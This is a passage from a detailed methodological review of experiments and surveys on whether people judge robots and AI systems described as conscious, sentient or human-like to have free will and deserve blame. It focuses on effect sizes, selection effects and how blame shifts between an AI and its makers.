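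A manipulation check shouldn't decide whose answers count in the main comparison. Excluding people for failing an attention check unrelated to consciousness is safer, especially if the check comes before the text. The exclusions in the Georgia State study were mostly for inattention, although people may also give up on a questionnaire because of what they have just read.

### Losing money to a robot

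The same problem affects studies that ask about a robot's mind in more detail. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues had 48 Japanese participants in their twenties play a game for money against a small robot, a computer and a woman they believed was another participant.

In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to demand more or to give way. If only one demanded more, that player won 100 yen and the other got 20. If both demanded more, they each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, they got nothing. The researchers told participants, falsely, that people averaged 500 yen. The partner demanded more in six of the ten rounds, in random order, and every participant earned less than 500 yen.

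Participants rated each partner's experience and agency before and after the game. They also rated how responsible the partner was for the shortfall and how responsible they were themselves, and the researchers subtracted the self-rating from the partner's rating. Participants who rated the robot higher in experience after the game tended to hold it more responsible relative to themselves (correlation of .34), and those who rated it higher in agency tended to hold it less responsible (−.43). Ratings of the robot from before the game did not correlate significantly with responsibility. For the human and the computer, neither experience nor agency correlated significantly with responsibility.

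Kawai and colleagues conclude that seeing more experience in the robot increased the responsibility people assigned to it. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers propose which measured variables affect which others and check how well the resulting equations fit the data. But a good fit does not establish the direction of an effect, and the researchers did not vary how much feeling the robot seemed to have. A player who thought the robot had greedily cost them money might therefore have rated it higher on desire and rage, which are both items on the experience scale.

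The sample is too small for the timing of the ratings to show which explanation is right. If a stable readiness to see minds in machines produced the correlation, ratings from before the game should also correlate with responsibility. If losing money made people see more feeling in the robot, the *change* in experience ratings should correlate with responsibility, but that correlation was only .05. With 48 people, a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The observed correlation of .34 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .06 to .57.

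The negative correlation for agency also differs from the result of the 2007 mind survey, in which people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment. People in that survey were judging a death the character had definitely caused. In the game it was unclear whose choices had led to the poor result, and players may have doubted that a clever robot was at fault.

Kawai and colleagues mention that negative attitudes towards robots and previous experience with them could influence the answers too. They also cite evidence that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures and to attribute more agency to artificial agents. If a researcher pooled Japanese participants with participants from a country with neither tendency, people who saw more agency in the robot would blame it less on average, even if perceived agency had no effect on blame.

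Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, reviews research on how people perceive AI and cites a 2025 finding by Colombatto and colleagues that people who attribute consciousness to an AI may be less willing to follow its advice. General enthusiasm for AI should make them more willing, so it does not explain every finding of this sort. But this finding, too, is a correlation.

### Surveys of who thinks AI is conscious

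Recent surveys are mostly about chatbots or AI systems in general, and their results depend heavily on the question. In 2024, Colombatto and Fleming found that two thirds of their respondents thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Futurism reported that two thirds of them seemed to believe ChatGPT is conscious. Comșa describes the same result more cautiously, saying that a majority were willing to attribute some possibility of felt experience to language models.

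Dreksler and colleagues asked people how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% among the US public and 1% among 582 AI researchers. The averages were higher, at about 16% and 12%, because some people gave much larger figures.

Other surveys have asked different questions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed people from more than 70 countries and found that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person can have that feeling without believing it is accurate. Lucius Caviola and Ali Ladak asked 1,202 US participants whether future AI could become conscious. According to Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* (2026), 45% thought it impossible, 23% thought it possible and the rest were unsure.

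Any comparison between believers and doubters depends on who counts as a believer. A researcher who counts everyone who gives a probability above zero that the robot is conscious will get a large group, many of whom merely decline to rule consciousness out. Another who counts only people who give more than 50% will get a smaller, more convinced group. The two researchers could find different gaps between believers and doubters in how much they blame the robot, even if they surveyed the same people.

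Strong majorities of both the public and the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. This does not show that consciousness makes people assign more responsibility, because respondents answered only about AI systems that they were confident had subjective experience, not about systems that lack it. Someone who wants every powerful AI system to be accountable, conscious or not, would also agree.

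### What such comparisons are good for

Grouping people by whether they say a robot is conscious is a sensible way to describe public opinion. If a robot injures someone and the public argues about who is to blame, people who call the robot conscious will probably be more willing to blame it. A lawyer or politician can use this association to predict the argument without knowing why the association exists. The grouping can also show that people disagree even when their average answer is near the midpoint.

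Yes/no comparisons are also useful for planning experiments. Nahmias and colleagues used the results of one to design their second study. The largest gap in that comparison was for reactive emotions, which is at least consistent with the idea that feeling and caring matter most.

It is risky to treat the difference between the yes and no groups' ratings of free will and responsibility as an upper limit on the effect of belief. A general tendency to see minds in things or to agree with questions would inflate the difference, but a yes/no answer is a crude measure of belief, and crude measurement usually shrinks a difference. Some kinds of selection may shrink it as well.

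Researchers often try to correct such comparisons by adjusting for covariates, which are measured characteristics such as age, education or use of AI. In effect, they compare people who say yes with otherwise similar people who say no. In the example with 200 people, this works perfectly if the researcher knows who is a generous rater and who is a sceptic. Within each type there is no gap, so the adjusted difference is zero.

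In practice, the researcher has only a questionnaire to identify each person's type. Suppose it classifies 80% of each type correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to whether people say yes. Among those it labels generous, people who say yes average 4.88 and those who say no average 4.00. Among those it labels sceptical, the averages are 4.00 and 3.12. The gap within each group is about 0.88 points, down from 1.2 before adjustment, although the true effect is zero. Adjusting for a fairly good measure of the right trait removes only about a quarter of the error, and adjusting for age or education would probably remove less.

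It would help to measure people's readiness to see minds before they read the story, using machines that do not appear in it, so that the story cannot influence the answers. But adjusting for background traits cannot help if people infer consciousness from free will. And if believing that a robot is conscious makes people see emotions in it, and seeing emotions makes them think it has free will, then comparing only people who see equal emotion in the robot removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

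## Experiments that tell people whether a humanoid robot is conscious

Shepherd, and later Nahmias and colleagues, randomly assigned some participants to read that a humanoid robot is conscious, so a selection effect cannot explain a large difference between the groups within either study. The two studies described the robots in nearly the same words. In both, participants who read that the robot was conscious gave it higher free will ratings, but the effect was about six times as large in Shepherd's study.

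### Sal steals or returns a wallet

Shepherd recruited 179 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They answered by October 2014, when the paper came out online. Each read one of four versions of the wallet story, in which the machines were either conscious or not and Sal either stole the wallet or returned it to its owner.

Participants were told more than once whether the machines were conscious. They first read a paragraph listing what the machines do or do not experience, and the nonconscious version added that they feel no pain even when they say "Ouch!". The story then introduced Sal as a conscious or a nonconscious humanoid machine.

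Participants rated their agreement that Sal acted of his own free will on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 (SD 1.25) when they were told Sal was conscious and 2.97 (SD 1.53) when they were told he was not. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so participants on average agreed in the first case and disagreed in the second. The two averages differ by about 1.43 standard deviations (d). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 1.10 to 1.76.

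Shepherd reports the same result as F = 90.23 with a partial eta squared of .34. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value this large would almost never occur by chance. The partial eta squared means that the claim accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings that was not due to what Sal did with the wallet.

The methods text reverses the scale, labelling 1 "strongly agree" and 6 "strongly disagree". This must be a mistake, because Shepherd treats high numbers as agreement throughout the results.

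Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no significant difference to free will ratings (p = .71), and the claim about consciousness had about the same effect in both cases (p = .94 for a difference). An urge to blame may have distorted judgments about the violent Jim, but the result for Sal helps to rule out that explanation, because people have no reason to blame a robot for returning a wallet.

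Shepherd does not report the averages for the statements about responsibility, blame, and whether Sal was in control and decided to act, but says they closely tracked those for free will. So people evidently held the conscious Sal more responsible, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Shepherd did not ask participants whether they believed that Sal was conscious. The closest question was whether it "makes sense to suppose" that a machine could behave just like a human and be conscious, or behave that way without being conscious. Of the 83 people who answered about the conscious Sal, 76 agreed. Of the 94 who answered about the nonconscious Sal, 68 agreed. The other 26 may still have thought of Sal as conscious to some degree, which would have made the two groups' ratings more alike. Even the people who agreed may not have believed what they were told about Sal, because a person can find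 that a supposition makes sense without believing it.

### The same robots without a story

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall published their second study in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020). The participants were again undergraduates at Georgia State University, with an average age of 20. The researchers recruited 474 and analysed the answers of 278. (They give the number removed as 198, which would leave 276, but their statistics match 278.)

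Some of the participants removed had left the questionnaire unfinished, rushed it or failed attention checks. Others had read a third version of the text, in which the robots are conscious but their consciousness doesn't affect what they do. Nahmias and colleagues left this version out for brevity. Answers to it did not differ significantly from answers to the version in which the robots are simply conscious, and the researchers think this was probably because the idea was hard to get across. If a third of the participants read the third version, about 158 people were removed for that reason. About 38 of the other 316, or 12%, were then removed for the other reasons, close to the 13% in the first study.

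The 278 participants read either that the robots learn from experience or that they come preprogrammed, which again made no detectable difference. They also read one of two claims about consciousness. In the conscious version, the robots have components that enable conscious experiences, and they actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions. In the nonconscious version, they process information and behave in just the same ways but only appear to have these experiences. The descriptions included neither the wallet nor the scenes from the first study, such as Taylor's hand in the car door. Participants then rated the same general statements about what such robots can do and deserve.

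The claim raised free will ratings by 0.31 of a point on the seven-point scale (F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05). The effect size, d, was about 0.24, with a confidence interval from just above 0 to 0.47. With this many participants, F has to reach about 3.88 to be significant, so slightly different answers from a few students could have made the effect nonsignificant. The researchers had predicted the effect, which makes it more credible, but the results are compatible with both an effect too small to matter and one of nearly medium size.

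### No detectable change in responsibility

For moral responsibility, F was 0.80, which corresponds to a d of about 0.11 but does not show which group scored higher. If the conscious robots scored higher, as expected, the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.34, so responsibility could have risen by as much as free will appeared to. If they scored lower, it runs from −0.34 to 0.13. Either way, the result is also compatible with a small fall in responsibility, which moral typecasting predicts.

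The experiment was too small to settle this. If the claim really raised responsibility by d = 0.24, an experiment with 278 participants would detect the increase only about half the time. The researchers would have needed roughly 550 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The results also don't show that consciousness matters for free will but not for responsibility, even though only the effect on free will was significant. That conclusion requires evidence that the two effects differ from each other. If both went in the same direction, they differ by 0.13, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. This is true even if people's ratings on the two scales correlated at .79, which is about the highest correlation the scales' reliability allows and would make the comparison as precise as possible.

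However, the experiment is evidence against an effect on responsibility as large as Shepherd's effect on free will. If the true d were above 1, an F as low as 0.80 would be extremely unlikely.

### Beside the gap between yes and no

The table compares the effects of the claim with the yes/no gaps from the first study. The middle column uses the formula d = 2 × √(F/278), which assumes equal group sizes. For responsibility, reasoning and understanding minds, the intervals also assume that the robots described as conscious scored higher.

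| Scale | Reading "conscious" instead of "not conscious": d (95% interval) | Saying yes instead of no: smallest possible d |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.47) | 0.82 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.11 (−0.13 to 0.34) | 0.65 |
| Basic emotions | 0.44 (0.21 to 0.68) | 0.98 |
| Reactive emotions | 0.31 (0.08 to 0.55) | 1.18 |
| Conscious sensation | 0.56 (0.32 to 0.80) | 0.98 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.32) | 1.06 |
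| Understanding minds | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.42) | 1.10 |

For free will, the gap between people who answered yes and people who answered no is at least three times the effect of being told whether the robot is conscious. For responsibility, it is about six times that effect. The contrast is greatest for reasoning, as we would expect from a selection effect.

But subtracting one column from the other would not give the size of the selection effect. The vignettes differed: the first study's showed robots shivering and apologising and made no claim about consciousness. More importantly, the two columns compare groups whose beliefs differ by different amounts. People who say the robots are conscious and people who say they aren't disagree by definition, whereas reading a few sentences about a robot's consciousness may barely change what someone thinks.

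### Why Shepherd's effect was so much larger

The two d values for free will differ by about 1.2, nearly six standard errors, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Something about the texts, the questions or the participants must have mattered.

The most promising difference in the texts is Shepherd's clause about deliberation. Readers who took it to mean that the nonconscious machines do not deliberate at all had practically been told that Sal did not choose to take the wallet. Ratings of whether Sal decided to act tracked those for free will, which fits this explanation. In the Georgia State experiment, where neither version mentioned deliberation, ratings of reasoning and reflection hardly differed between the versions.

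Shepherd found the same pattern in experiments with human characters. In one, 144 participants gave Jim average free will ratings of about 5.6 when he punched with the hand he could consciously control and about 2.5 when he punched with his uncontrolled left hand. The partial eta squared was .79, far above the .34 for Sal.

A later experiment gave the character some control in both versions and found a much smaller effect. *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will* (Shepherd, 2017) describes Mr. Q, who sometimes utters obscenities when he is angry and wishes he didn't. His self-control depends on brain mechanisms that are conscious in one version and nonconscious in the other. In both, the mechanisms give him enough control to hold back if they are focused in the right way. The story also varied whether he held back and whether the laws of nature fixed everything that happens in his universe.

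Across these variations, the 456 people in the analysis gave average free will ratings of about 4.6 on a seven-point scale when the mechanisms were conscious and 3.9 when they were not. Making self-control nonconscious had a fairly modest effect (d of about 0.45), less than a third of the very large effect of taking away Sal's conscious control of a hand. The comparison is loose, because Mr. Q is a human who is conscious in every version.

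Even on its own, the word "nonconscious" may suggest a lack of control. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, argue that people mostly use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control of oneself. Shepherd applied the label directly to Sal, just before Sal acted. Nahmias and colleagues wrote mainly about conscious *experiences*, which is harder to interpret as being about control. Researchers could test this by running the wallet story with and without the clause about deliberation and, separately, with and without the label.

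Another difference is that Shepherd asked about one act by one machine, while Nahmias and colleagues asked what a whole class of robots can do. Some philosophers think concrete stories distort judgments of free will by provoking an emotional reaction. To explain the larger effect, however, a concrete story would have to make the consciousness claim matter more, because simply making people readier to call an agent free would raise the ratings of both versions of Sal. The claim might matter more if, for example, readers found it easier to apply to a particular machine than to robots in general. But Mr. Q's story is also concrete, and its effect was not especially large.

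Using single statements does not help much either. Averaging several statements removes some of the noise in people's answers, so a scale should normally show a larger d than a single statement. If the claim had shifted answers to all eight statements in the free will scale equally, a typical one would have shown a d of only about 0.16, judging from the scale's consistency.

The claim may not have affected responses to all eight statements equally. Three of them use the words "free will", and the others are about things such as choices, control and programmers. If the claim had changed responses to only those three, each would have had to rise by about 0.83 of a point to produce the overall increase of 0.31. That is still far below Shepherd's 2.01, even though Shepherd's scale was shorter. Including the other five statements could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably only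 a small part.

The participants differed too. Most of Shepherd's were men recruited online, whereas those at Georgia State were students, about 70% of them women. Sytsma and Snater had a much more varied sample and checked for differences between groups. Their chapter's *Supplemental Materials* report that 886 people from over 100 countries, aged 16 to 75, judged an exact duplicate of themselves, either an android or a biological copy. Age had almost no correlation with whether they thought the duplicate would have free will (.03 for the android and .02 for the copy). Women rated the android's free will about half a point lower than men did, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

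These figures show how high people's ratings are, but the puzzle is how much a claim changes those ratings. Students could give robots the same ratings as other adults and still be harder to persuade. Testing this would require an experiment that gave both groups the same text.

### How far readers believed the claim

Nahmias and colleagues do not report how many participants accepted the claim, but ratings of the four statements about conscious sensation give some indication. These statements describe the robots as *experiencing* music, art, smells and the softness of a blanket, not just processing them. People who read that the robots are conscious rated the statements 0.91 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who read that the robots are not.

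That is a small change for a text that practically gives readers the answer. The d of 0.56 means that if you picked one reader of each version at random, the one told that the robots are *not* conscious would attribute more sensation to them about 35% of the time. By contrast, a description of Corion, the office assistant discussed earlier, separated the two groups' beliefs about sentience by 63 points out of 100.

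Perhaps the claim had little effect on free will because it changed few minds. A simple way to correct for this is to divide the change in free will by the change in belief:

0.31 / 0.91 = 0.34

On this estimate, each additional point of belief in the robots' sensations raises their free will rating by about a third of a point. Even if the 0.91 were exact, the uncertainty in the 0.31 means the increase could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.68 points.

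The calculation assumes that the text changed free will ratings only by changing beliefs about sensation, which is doubtful because the text also says that the robots have emotions. Ratings of basic emotions rose by 0.59 of a point and ratings of reactive emotions by 0.40. Dividing the change in free will ratings by these figures instead gives 0.53 and 0.78 points of free will per point of belief. The three results cannot all be separate effects, since each attributes the whole change in free will ratings to one belief. Beliefs about emotion may well account for most of the change, because they predicted free will ratings in the researchers' mediation analysis and beliefs about sensation did not. The 0.34 is therefore best read as a rough ratio between the changes in free will and sensation ratings for this particular text, which made claims about both sensation and emotion.

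Used that way, the conversion rate suggests that weak belief could explain much of the disagreement with Shepherd. Suppose the text had separated the two groups' beliefs about sensation by 63% of the scale, as the Corion descriptions did for beliefs about sentience. That is about 3.8 points. At 0.34 points of free will per point of belief, it would raise free will ratings by about 1.3 points, which is a d of about 1.0 given the spread of those ratings. To match Shepherd's d of 1.43, the groups' beliefs would have to differ by 5.4 points on a scale only 6 points wide. Weak belief is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though it would be enough if the conversion rate were near the top of its range. The calculation also assumes that every point of belief has the same effect, which nobody has tested.

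The same reasoning allows a fairer comparison with the yes and no groups. Measured in units of spread, the gap between those groups was 84% as large for free will as for sensation, and 66% as large for responsibility. In the randomised experiment, the effect on free will was 42% as large as the effect on sensation, and the effect on responsibility was 19% as large. So even after allowing for how little the text changed people's beliefs, the yes/no gaps are about two to three and a half times as large as expected from the experiment. Selection could plausibly explain the difference, but the randomised estimates are uncertain enough that the true experimental figure for free will could be as high as 84%.

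Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, however, changed people's beliefs about a humanoid's consciousness without making any claim about consciousness. Participants from Mechanical Turk read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. One version described its mechanisms as deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour, and the other described them as indeterministic, so that the same inputs can lead to different behaviour.

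On a seven-point scale, people rated the statement that the machine is probably conscious 2.54 on average when the machine was deterministic and 4.17 when it was indeterministic. The statement mentioned conscious decisions as well as colours and emotions. When the researchers removed the mention of decisions and asked new participants, the averages were 2.71 and 3.98.

Both differences, 1.63 and 1.27 points, are larger than the 0.91 that Nahmias and colleagues produced by saying outright whether their robots were conscious. The comparison is only rough, because the questions and participants were different, but it suggests that people draw their own conclusions about consciousness from how a machine works, and that these conclusions can outweigh what a researcher tells them. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that the Georgia State students may have kept thinking of the robots as fully preprogrammed.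 If so, that could have made it harder for them to accept that the robots were conscious.

Most of these averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the Mechanical Turk participants were not especially inclined to see machines as conscious. If Shepherd's participants were similar, many who read that Sal was conscious had to change their minds to accept it, while those who read that he was not conscious had less to revise. Shepherd did not ask participants what they believed, so there is no way to tell how many changed their minds.

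### Aliens, animals and other machines

These later experiments varied the design instead of repeating the wallet story. The group at Georgia State also varied the design, because it wanted to know whether people deny robots free will because they think robots lack consciousness or simply because robots are robots. Aliens can help separate these explanations, since an alien can lack consciousness without having been built.

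*When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, 2019) summarises the results on a neuroethics blog. The researchers described humanoid robots or aliens as having or lacking conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. Free will ratings generally followed emotions more closely than they followed sensations or intelligence. People were also more willing to attribute free will to aliens than to robots.

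Nahmias takes the alien result to mean that many people think a biological body matters as well as conscious feeling. If so, telling people that a robot is conscious would have a limited effect, because the robot would still lack a biological body. The result could have other causes, though. For example, readers may have been thinking about the fact that robots have programmers and aliens do not.

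Nahmias also suggests that people may hold intelligent, nonconscious robots or aliens responsible even when they are less willing to say they have free will. This would explain why ratings of free will rose in the group's second study and ratings of responsibility did not. But that study was too small to establish a difference between the two, so it only weakly supports the idea.

A third experiment by Björnsson and Shepherd provides some support. Some participants read about humanoids whose makers can predict and control what they do, and others read about humanoids whose makers cannot. This difference changed ratings of free will (p = .001) but had no detectable effect on ratings of moral responsibility or consciousness. The same caution applies, since only about 150 people read these versions.

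Sytsma and Snater's study of android duplicates allows a firmer comparison between free will and responsibility, because the same 482 people rated both. Their average rating was 4.35 for the statement that the android would have free will and 4.88 for the statement that it would be responsible for its actions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But some participants may not have been thinking of blame, because "responsible for its actions" can mean merely that the android caused them.

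The duplicates also provide an indirect test of whether people hold a machine less responsible when they think it feels less. People thought the android was less likely than the biological copy to feel pain when injured (4.25 against 4.88), yet they rated the two almost equally responsible (4.88 against 4.95). The confidence interval for the difference in responsibility runs from about d = −0.10 to 0.17, much narrower than the one from Georgia State, and excludes all but a small difference between these two duplicates. Consciousness could still affect responsibility, because people thought the android and the copy about equally likely to be conscious (4.70 against 4.79), so this comparison barely tests it.

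People's judgments of free will and responsibility differ in the opposite direction for animals. Nahmias reports that people attribute nearly as much free will to dogs and dolphins as to human adults. Few people would think a dog morally responsible for stealing a sandwich. People who rate a robot's free will highly may therefore mean that it does what it wants, without judging that it deserves blame.

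## Experiments that describe an AI system as sentient or give it a human-like mind

The Georgia State text changed students' beliefs about robots only a little. Experiments about software have changed some beliefs much more. Several also had participants judge how much blame the company behind a system deserves, so they can test whether people blame an AI's makers less when it seems more human-like.

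### An assistant that enjoys the breeze

Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments about Corion, the fictional office assistant, with 2,702 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

The second experiment, with 256 people, produced the average sentience ratings of 69 and 6 out of 100 mentioned earlier. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure when a breeze cools the room. The other Corion feels nothing and cannot perceive its surroundings.

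The sentient description also raised perceived autonomy, by about 37 points out of 100 (d = 1.64). Participants rated autonomy by answering questions such as whether Corion can control itself and decide its own goals, which are similar to the questions about robots in Nahmias and colleagues' free will scale. The effect is larger than the one Shepherd found for Sal's free will (d = 1.43).

Participants may have rated the nonsentient Corion less autonomous for reasons other than its lack of feeling, though. It cannot detect its surroundings, so it can hardly respond to them, which gave participants grounds for a lower rating whatever they thought about its feelings. Sal, by contrast, behaves identically whether or not it is conscious. At Georgia State, where the robots also behaved the same in both versions, the claim that they were conscious hardly changed ratings of reasoning.

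The first experiment, with 254 people, varied autonomy instead. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when the breeze comes in, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind, while the other Corion stays off until someone turns it on. The autonomous description raised perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 and perceived sentience by about 30 points (d = 1.30). Participants evidently inferred each trait from the other.

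### Describing sentience and autonomy separately

In the third and fourth experiments, every participant read whether Corion was sentient and whether it was autonomous. The four combinations were assigned at random. This design shows the effect of describing Corion as sentient when participants don't have to guess whether it is autonomous.

The table shows the effect (Cohen's d) of reading that Corion is sentient. The values for the last two experiments come from the reported F statistics and assume groups of equal size.

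| Outcome | Experiment 2: autonomy not described (256 people) | Experiment 3: autonomy described (741 people) | Experiment 4: autonomy described (1,451 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy of Corion | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| General mind perception of Corion | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Belief that AIs deserve good treatment | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Belief that fairness applies to AIs | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
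| Belief that AI may harm people | 0.32 | None detected | None detected |
| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.30 | −0.15 | None detected |

Once the text described Corion's autonomy, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell to about a quarter of its earlier size. Most of the original effect therefore seems to have come from readers guessing at Corion's autonomy when the text didn't describe it. Readers may make similar guesses about the nonconscious Sal.

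Some effect remained even after people had read whether Corion sets its own goals, possibly because people partly mean autonomy when they talk about sentience. In a pilot study, Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 people to rank the capacities that belong to each concept. Free will ranked high for autonomy, as expected, but people also associated it with sentience, along with emotions, self-awareness and humanlike intelligence. For these people, calling an AI sentient already suggests that it has free will.

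Labelling the descriptions as being about autonomy or sentience doesn't seem to explain the remaining effect. The first three experiments used these labels and the fourth didn't, but the effect on perceived autonomy was almost the same in the third and fourth.

(The paper lists 114 people excluded from the fourth experiment's "neither" group for failing an attention check, against 9 to 22 from the others. That would be a worrying imbalance, but the totals add up only if the number is 14.)

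The results for threat were less consistent. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while describing it as sentient did so only in the second. The sentient description increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and did not change it in the last. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's arrival between the second and third experiments may have contributed, or that people reacted differently once the text separated sentience from autonomy.

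The researchers also combined all 42 effects from the four experiments. The average effect (d) was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Overall, describing an AI as sentient changed people's answers more than describing it as autonomous, even when the researchers left out perceived autonomy and perceived sentience. Because the averages combine manipulation checks, where d was often above 2, with opinions about policy, where it was near zero, they don't measure the size of any particular reaction.

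None of the four experiments measured blame, and the researchers did not ask whether Corion deserved its boss's reproach. Perceived autonomy is a poor substitute for a measure of blame, because a participant could think that Corion sets its own goals and still blame whoever built it for the mistake.

### A name, a dog and a favourite film

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) measured blame in three studies. Prolific participants completed them in January and February 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

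In Study 1, each of 180 people read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one story, a photo program called Mia labels pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI puts high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7 on three questions about agency (whether it is aware of what is happening around it, can plan and can make intentional decisions) and two about experience (whether it can feel emotions and has a personality). They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

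The AI received 7.8% of the responsibility on average. People who saw more mind in it assigned it more, with correlations of .36 for agency and .39 for experience. When Joo entered both in one model, each extra point of experience was associated with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility, and each extra point of agency with only 1. In the 2007 mind survey, by contrast, deserved punishment was associated mainly with agency. The average experience rating in Joo's study was 1.57, close to the lowest possible score, so the result depends heavily on the minority who saw any feeling in the AI. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways that could explain the correlation.

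Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give some reason to doubt one possible explanation, a general readiness to see minds in AI. They asked 199 US adults to act as mock jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. The AI's share correlated at only .12 with perceived agency and .11 with perceived experience. The upper limits of the confidence intervals, .25 and .26, are below Joo's correlations.

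The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants use in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story. Also, 66% of the mock jurors rated their everyday systems at zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with blame. Blame may depend on how readers see the particular system, but it is unclear whether people blamed Mia because they saw a mind in it or the reverse.

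Joo's other two studies used random assignment. In Study 2, 163 people read about the vaccine AI or an AI that censored important news, though because of a technical fault some read one story and others read two. One version described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*, while the other gave it no such persona. Participants then rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

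Study 3 had 101 participants and one story, in which a video company's AI shows violent clips to a three-year-old. This time the AI's persona was Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who has "situational awareness and can make intentional decisions". In the earlier studies only the AI had a clear role, so this story also explained what the programmer, the company and its AI management team did. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility, as in Study 1.

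| Party | Study 2, no persona (1 to 7) | Study 2, persona (1 to 7) | Study 3, no persona (share) | Study 3, persona (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | Not asked | Not asked | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The persona raised the AI's fault rating in Study 2 (p = .02, d of about 0.37). It also raised the AI's share of responsibility in Study 3 (d = 0.35), but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of .04 suggests, because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p of about .085, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 9.4.

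Joo also dropped nine people for failing a manipulation check, which can make the two groups differ in more than the text they read. In a group of about 50, the entire difference would appear if only five people each gave Tony 44 points more than they would have given a nameless algorithm.

Still, the two studies had similar results. Pooling them gives an effect size of about d = 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Personas like Tay and Tony probably make people blame an AI somewhat more.

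It is much less clear that perceived consciousness is the reason. Neither text describes the AI as conscious, but Tony's description nearly answers two of the three agency questions, the ones about awareness and intentional decisions. People normally blame someone more for an intentional act, so Tony's share of the blame could rise even if nobody thought he felt anything. Participants rated Tony only 2.21 out of 7 for experience, compared with 1.23 for the AI without a persona.

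Tay's description avoids this problem, but it also changes who seems to make the decision. With the persona, "Tay determined the order" in which medical workers would get the vaccine. Without it, the university's program "was used to determine the order", which suggests that a person used it. Participants could have blamed Tay more because of this difference in wording. Tay was also the name of a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 for offensive tweets. If participants had remembered it, we would expect them to like or trust Joo's Tay less, but they did not.

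### Blame for the company

Developers could try to avoid responsibility for harm by claiming that their AI is conscious and made up its own mind, according to an article in Scientific American. Joo calls this kind of shift moral scapegoating, in which people blame one party less as they shift blame to another. Comșa cites Joo's paper as evidence that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to transfer responsibility to it.

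The evidence that blame moves from other parties to the AI is weaker than the evidence that the AI gets more blame. In Study 3, the company's share of the blame fell by 6.3 percentage points (one-tailed p = .045). Joo had predicted that some other party would receive less blame, but not which one. A one-tailed test is hard to justify when the party was chosen afterwards from four candidates. With a two-tailed test, p is about .09 and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 1 point.

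The AI's share of the blame rose by 4.4 points and the programmer's by 2.8. If both changes are real, some of the company's blame moved to the programmer rather than to the AI.

In Study 2, where the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, the company's fault rating rose by 0.4 of a point when the AI had a persona. The increase was not significant (p = .08), but the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.83, so if the persona reduced the company's rating at all, the reduction was probably very small. The programmer's rating rose by a similar amount. A story about a man with a dog may have been more engaging, and participants may have judged everyone in it a little more harshly.

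When shares of blame must total 100%, blame can appear to shift from one party to another even if it hasn't. Suppose someone thinks the company and the programmer each deserve 6 points of blame and the AI deserves 2. The company's share is 6/14, or 43%. If giving the AI a persona raises its blame to 3 points, the company's share falls to 6/15, or 40%, although the person blames the company as much as before.

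This could explain all of Joo's result in Study 3. If the AI's extra 4.4 points had come from the other parties in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points, well within the confidence interval. In Study 1, the company's share fell by about 3 points for each extra point of perceived mind, about twice what a proportional loss would produce. This is better evidence that people shift blame from the company to the AI, but it comes from grouping participants by their own answers.

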